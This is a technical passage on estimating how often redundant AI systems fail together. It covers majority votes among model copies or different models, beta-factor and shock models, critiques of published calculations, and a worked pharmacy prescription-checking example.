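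If the pharmacy can tolerate 1 in 100, one copy meets the target on its own. If it can tolerate only 1 in 1,000, β would have to be below about 0.09, so the design misses the target at every value the pharmacy considers plausible. The exact value of β matters only for targets in between. A target of 1 in 150 requires a β below 0.67, and the pharmacy would have to run a test to find out whether β is that low. It could give a second copy 100 dangerous prescriptions that the first had wrongly passed, and so estimate the chance of a shared failure to within about ten percentage points.

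The reply holds only if the bounds are sound. If the pharmacy had taken its upper limit from the IEC checklist, it would have assumed a β of at most 0.1 and approved designs it should have rejected. A bound should therefore come from tests of similar models on similar work, with a generous margin, and the analysis should show the value of β at which the decision would change.

Giving no credit for redundancy (β = 1) is the better policy if an undetected joint failure could kill someone, if attackers can choose the inputs, or if the operator has to convince a regulator and has no tests of its own. It suits only harms that require every copy to fail. If any one copy can do the damage, as at the bank, β = 1 is the most optimistic assumption.

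A bounded β is more useful when an operator is comparing designs, deciding what to test next or handling errors that it can correct. Copies can also be worth running even if they get no credit in the safety case. At a β of 0.95, a second copy would stop about 50 of every 1,000 dangerous prescriptions that the first one passed. But the pharmacy would also have to deal with the second copy's false alarms, and none of these models accounts for that extra work.

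## Calculating the risk of a redundant AI system and checking the result

To calculate how often the whole system fails, an analyst needs values for Q_t and β, as well as the probability that whatever combines the copies' answers fails. The analyst should then compare the result with joint failures on inputs that weren't used to make the estimates. Published calculations for AI systems show how easily an error can go unnoticed without this check.

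### A two-out-of-three vote with a fallible voter

The pharmacy follows the majority of three instances. Call the program that counts their answers the voter, and let v be the probability that it gives a wrong verdict whatever the instances said. It might, for example, search each answer for the word "safe" and find it inside "unsafe". The system fails if the voter fails, or if the voter works and at least two instances are wrong. Under the beta-factor model,

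P(at least two wrong) = βQ_t + (1 − βQ_t)(3q² − 2q³), where q = (1 − β)Q_t

P(wrong verdict) = v + (1 − v) × P(at least two wrong).

The table gives the chance of a wrong verdict if each instance gets 1 prescription in 100 wrong.

| β | Perfect voter | Voter fails once in 1,000 | Voter fails once in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.13% | 1.03% |
| 0.1 | 0.12% | 0.22% | 1.12% |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 0.61% | 1.50% |
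| 0.9 | 0.90% | 1.00% | 1.89% |
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.10% | 1.99% |

At β = 0.9, a voter that fails once in 1,000 prescriptions cancels the benefit of voting. In general, voting is more reliable than a single instance only if the voter's failure rate v is below about (1 − β)Q_t, the rate at which an instance fails independently of the others. This limit falls as the copies share a larger fraction of their failures, so the voter has to be more reliable.

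These figures leave out causes that mislead exactly two instances. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a shock model that allows for them. In this model, some cases put all the instances in a shared-failure state, in which each still errs independently but at a different rate. Suppose 1 per cent of prescriptions do this, and each instance is wrong with probability 0.9 on those and 0.001 on the rest. Each instance is then wrong on 1 per cent of all prescriptions, and when one is wrong, a second is also wrong 81 per cent of the time. A beta-factor model with β = 0.81 predicts an error rate of 0.81 per cent for a vote of three or of nine. The shock model gives 0.97 per cent for three and 1.00 per cent for nine, so a vote of nine is no better than one instance.

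The same paper compares two ways of combining nine votes. The system can count them all together, or three leads can each take the majority of three votes and then vote among themselves. If each worker errs independently on 10 per cent of cases, the single count is wrong on 0.09 per cent and the two-level vote on 0.23 per cent. Adding the shared-failure state from the pharmacy example raises these to 1.1 and 1.2 per cent, so the choice between them hardly matters.

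### Three different models reading hazard pages

Tunctürk and colleagues did a calculation of this kind and compared it with test results. Their system looks up a chemical on the European Chemicals Agency website, captures the page as images and has a language model extract the official hazard statements. They replaced the single model with three (GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B) and kept each statement that at least two of them extracted. They counted an answer as correct only if its statements exactly matched the official record.

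Each model read saved pages for nine substances ten times, for a total of 270 calls. Three calls failed because of server errors and were left out. Two of the substances have one hazard statement and the other seven have more than one. Tunctürk and colleagues assumed that substances with more than one statement would make up 80 per cent of real use.

| System | Failed runs, one statement | Failed runs, several statements | Estimated failure probability |
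|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.0005–0.0361 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 0.0822–0.1263 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 0.3390–0.3769 |
| Vote, predicted | – | – | 0.0357–0.0620 |
| Vote, measured | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 0.0120–0.0499 |

The prediction uses only the models' separate results, assumes independent failures and sets the voter's failure probability at 0.001. It overlaps with the measured interval but is somewhat pessimistic. Voting clearly beat the two weaker models, but there is no sign that it beat the best one. An operator who already knows which model is best would have little reason to add the other two.

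Raising the common-cause fraction from 0 to 1 moved the predicted interval only from 0.0357–0.0620 to 0.0359–0.0723. The voter had a larger effect. A voter that fails on 5 per cent of demands raised the interval to 0.0830–0.1080, and its lower end was no better than the middle model's.

The calculation left out the voter's rule that when one model's answer is missing, the other two must agree. The only failure of the actual vote came from this rule. A server error removed Gemini's answer for acetone, and one of the two remaining models omitted a statement. The rule for missing answers therefore needs testing as well.

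The 267 completed calls covered only nine substances, so they are weaker evidence than 267 independent calls would be. If failures were independent, the two weaker models, Gemini and Qwen, should have failed together about three times, but they never did. However, all of Gemini's failures were on one substance and all of Qwen's were on three others. With seven substances to fail on, their failures would fall on different substances by chance four times in seven. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of calls, the interval for the best model widened to 0.0038–0.3351 and the interval for the predicted vote widened to 0.0484–0.4066.

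### What this test implies for identical copies

The common-cause fraction had little effect partly because the calculation defines it as a share of the best model's failures, since a cause that makes all three models fail can't occur more often than the best model fails. That model hardly ever failed, so even a fraction of 1 added little to the predicted risk. Most of that risk came from the two weaker models failing on the same substance.

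Identical copies have no strongest member to set such a limit. When copies of the pharmacy's cheaper model always failed together, the vote's error rate rose from 2.8 to 10 per cent. β can therefore matter for copies even though it had little effect in the hazard test.

The repeated runs are better evidence about copies than the vote is. Gemini got one substance wrong in seven runs out of ten. A majority vote over three of those ten runs would have been wrong 82 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a single run. Three copies of Qwen would have done no better or worse than one, because on each substance it failed either every time or never. GPT-5-mini never failed, so its runs can't be used to estimate how its copies would fail together.

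The test also started from saved pages, so it excluded errors in finding or capturing the page. If the system had captured the wrong page, all three readers would have received it. Adding more readers can't correct that error, whether they are copies of the same model or different models.

### A correlation limit of 0.99 that should be below 0.00007

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) propose splitting work into small actions, running each one several times and taking the majority answer. They aim for 3.4 errors per million actions, a manufacturing quality standard, using models that each err 5 per cent of the time. They report that the design can tolerate an error correlation of about 0.99, but their formula implies a limit thousands of times lower.

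The formula bounds the error rate of the vote when errors have correlation ρ:

P(vote wrong) ≤ (1 − ρ)P_ind + ρQ_t.

P_ind is the error rate that the vote would have if all errors were independent. The right-hand side is the error rate in Anchan and Sen's shared-draw example. To find the largest tolerable correlation, set the right-hand side equal to the target T and solve for ρ:

ρ_max = (T − P_ind) / (Q_t − P_ind).

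Patel and colleagues instead print (Q_t − T) / (Q_t − P_ind), which is one minus the correct answer. Putting 0.99 back into the original formula gives about 49,500 errors per million, which exposes the mistake.

With the eleven runs in the example, P_ind is 5.8 per million, which exceeds the target of 3.4 per million, so the formula can't guarantee the target at any correlation. With 13 runs, P_ind falls to 1.0 per million, and the limit on ρ is about 0.00005. Even with unlimited runs, the limit is only T/Q_t = 0.0000034/0.05 = 0.000068.

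Patel and colleagues measured much higher correlations: 0.42 for one model, 0.18 after adding randomness to its answers, and about 0.08 for models from different families. At 0.08, the formula allows about 4,000 errors per million, over a thousand times the target.

The formula gives an upper bound, so the system could do better, for instance if wrong answers rarely agree. Patel and colleagues report reaching 3.4 errors per million in three business applications. But the correlation analysis does not support that figure, and demonstrating it by testing alone would take almost 900,000 different actions without an error. The calculation also has no term for the voter, although a language model makes the final choice among the answers in the winning group.

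Testing extreme values can quickly catch such slips. If the target equals the error rate that independent runs would achieve, the system can tolerate no correlation, so ρ_max should be 0. If the target equals the error rate of a single run, the system can tolerate any correlation, so ρ_max should be 1. The printed formula gives 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

### Why pairwise correlation can't determine the all-fail rate

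Even if the algebra were correct, limits of this kind would have a problem, because a correlation describes pairs of components and the system may depend on three or more. Suppose three checkers each examine the same 1,000 cases. Each is wrong on 100, and any two are both wrong on 40, so the correlation between any two checkers' errors is 0.33. The table shows two patterns that fit these numbers.

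| Pattern of errors | All three wrong | At least two wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All three share the same 40 errors and make their other errors alone | 40 | 40 |
| Each pair shares a different 40 errors, and each checker makes 20 alone | 0 | 120 |

A majority vote would be wrong three times as often with the second pattern, although all three checkers never fail together.

Copies of one model fail independently once the input is fixed, so copies given the same input can't produce the second pattern and can only approximate the first. With the same pairwise figures, three copies would all be wrong on between 16 and 36 cases in 1,000. The low end occurs if a quarter of the cases are difficult and each copy gets those wrong 40 per cent of the time. The high end occurs if every copy always fails on about 3.6 per cent of cases and seldom fails on the rest. For ten copies the range is far wider, from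 1 case in 38,000 to 1 in 28, so pairwise correlation is nearly useless for estimating how often they all fail, though it is a tolerable guide for three.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 different models from 21 providers on the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.0 to 8.1 per cent.

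Chen then fitted a statistical model to the pairs. It gives each language model a hidden score on every problem and allows the scores to be correlated. An answer counts as wrong when its score falls below a threshold. The fitted model predicted that all 67 language models would fail on 2.3 per cent of problems, less than half the observed rate. A simpler version, with one correlation for all pairs, was accurate for groups of two by design, but its predictions fell steadily further below the observed rate as Chen added language models. He attributes the extra joint failures to problems that make every language model fail at once, which act like lethal shocks.

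An earlier version of Chen's analysis wrongly put the gap at a factor of 32 because it used the correlation between right-or-wrong outcomes (0.53) instead of the correlation between hidden scores (0.78), which the method requires. Analysts who use a published correlation have to check which kind it is.

Wrong answer keys could account for a few of the 17 problems, since a mistake in the key makes every correct model look wrong. Chen guarded against this in a separate programming test by keeping only problems for which a known correct solution passed the grader. All 18 models still failed the same 5 of 63 problems.

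The all-fail rate also depends on the form of the question. At least one model correctly answered each of 79 multiple-choice science questions. When Chen removed the options and asked 18 models for free answers, all 18 failed on 10 questions. Guessing probably explains much of the difference, since 18 models guessing at random among four options would all be wrong on only about 1 question in 180. A multiple-choice test is therefore a poor way to estimate the all-fail rate of a system that writes free text.

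### How much different models reduce shared failure

If copies share too many failures, the obvious remedy is to use different models. The next table compares error correlations.

| Source and task | Same model | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, difficult multiple-choice questions | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli, relations between sentences | – | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true or false claims | – | 0.36 | 0.26 |
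| *Hidden Clones*, questions about images | – | 0.67 | 0.53 |

Only Chen's row compares copies directly with different models, and it suggests that replacing a copy with any different model helps far more than also changing developer. At an error rate of 15 per cent, when one copy has failed, a second copy also fails 83 per cent of the time (correlation 0.80), while a different model fails 47 per cent of the time (correlation 0.38). In a further test with models of similar accuracy, a vote of three different models was right about 2.7 percentage points more often than a vote of three answers from the best one. The advantage varied from 1 to 5 points depending on how Chen divided the data.

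*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* found a similar pattern in programs written by 12 models for 224 problems. It measures the improvement from voting as a share of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. Votes among three or five programs achieved 43 to 44 per cent of the expected improvement on average, but less than 30 per cent when one model had written all the programs. By the same measure, the pharmacy's vote among three copies of the cheaper model would achieve about 5 per cent.

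The evidence for using models from different families is weaker. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested the panel of nine AI judges that supplied the β of 0.46 in Ghanem and Al-Bander's model. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The three most correlated pairs all came from different families. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent. On two other sets of items, the best member was more accurate than the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

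Some of these shared errors may be disagreements over ambiguous sentences, because the "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 people. But on items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. Asking the models to reason before answering raised their correlation slightly. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), 17 models that answer questions about images were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

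Lower correlation doesn't always mean fewer joint failures, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain. For two models with error rates p_1 and p_2,

P(both wrong) = p_1p_2 + ρ√(p_1(1 − p_1)p_2(1 − p_2)).

Suppose two models from one family each accept 20 per cent of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Then 9.8 per cent of false claims get past both models. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family, which lowers the correlation to 0.26, reduces that to 8.2 per cent. If the replacement instead accepts 25 per cent of false claims at the same correlation, the figure is 9.5 per cent, so most of the benefit is lost.

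Gorbett and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to judge whether it treats a claim as true. With one kind of probe, pairs of models from different families jointly accepted 8.9 per cent of false claims, compared with 9.8 per cent for pairs from the same family. With another kind, pairs from different families did slightly worse, at 8.9 per cent against 8.4 per cent for pairs from the same family. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so measuring a particular pair makes more sense than relying on whether its models share a family.

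Choosing models by how they write may work a little better. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* measures how well two models' answers compress together, since answers with a similar structure compress better. From 38 models, it selects groups of five whose answers differ most in structure. Under a majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, against 12.7 for other groups of equal accuracy. All five members were wrong on 0.39 fewer questions per 100, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.05 to 0.72. The selection removed about a tenth of the wrong answers but left most of the shared failures.

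A mixed group can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions and the best model on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, and they often outvoted those that were right.

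### Checking the calculation

The most useful check is to predict joint failures on held-out inputs, which were not used to estimate the parameters. To check its estimates for the cheaper model (a Q_t of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.7), the pharmacy gives each of 1,000 new prescriptions to four instances. The last row of the table shows an invented result.

| Instances wrong | None | One | Two | Three | Four |
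|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted, independent failures | 656 | 292 | 49 | 4 | 0 |
| Predicted, beta-factor with β = 0.73 | 831 | 92 | 4 | 0 | 73 |
| Predicted, beta-binomial | 847 | 43 | 28 | 28 | 54 |
| Observed | 852 | 39 | 26 | 25 | 58 |

The last column rules out independence, but it doesn't show which of the other two models is better. If the beta-factor prediction of 73 were right, chance alone could still produce a count as low as 58. The middle columns clearly show that the beta-factor model is worse, because it predicts four prescriptions with two or three wrong answers and the pharmacy found 51. The analyst should therefore compare the whole predicted distribution with the observed counts, even if the system fails only when every copy does.

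Measuring rare failures takes many more inputs. If Q_t were 0.01 and β were 0.9, the pharmacy could expect about nine joint failures in 1,000 prescriptions. Nine observed failures are compatible with a true rate of 4 to 17 per 1,000. A test of this size can reveal that a prediction is ten times too low, but it would probably miss an error of 30 per cent.

The next step is to vary the assumptions by recalculating the result for the pharmacy's vote over the plausible ranges of Q_t, β and v, and then with a different failure model fitted to the same data. Lagos and Ávila found that models with the same pairwise β gave very different results for large groups, so varying β alone can make a result look more certain than it is.

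The pharmacy should report the outcome as an interval for how much the vote changes the error rate compared with one instance. Suppose Q_t lies between 0.7 and 1.3 per cent, β between 0.8 and 0.95, and v between 0 and 0.1 per cent. The vote is then wrong on 0.56 to 1.33 per cent of prescriptions, and one instance on 0.7 to 1.3 per cent. Comparing these ranges reveals little, because both mostly reflect the same uncertainty about Q_t. If the analyst uses the same Q_t for both, the vote could cut errors by up to 20 per cent or raise them by up to 9 per cent. The pharmacy would have to test the voter to find out which is nearer the truth.

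Finally, someone should read the inputs on which every copy failed. Some of these apparent failures may be mistakes in the answer key, and others may point to a shared cause that the pharmacy can fix.
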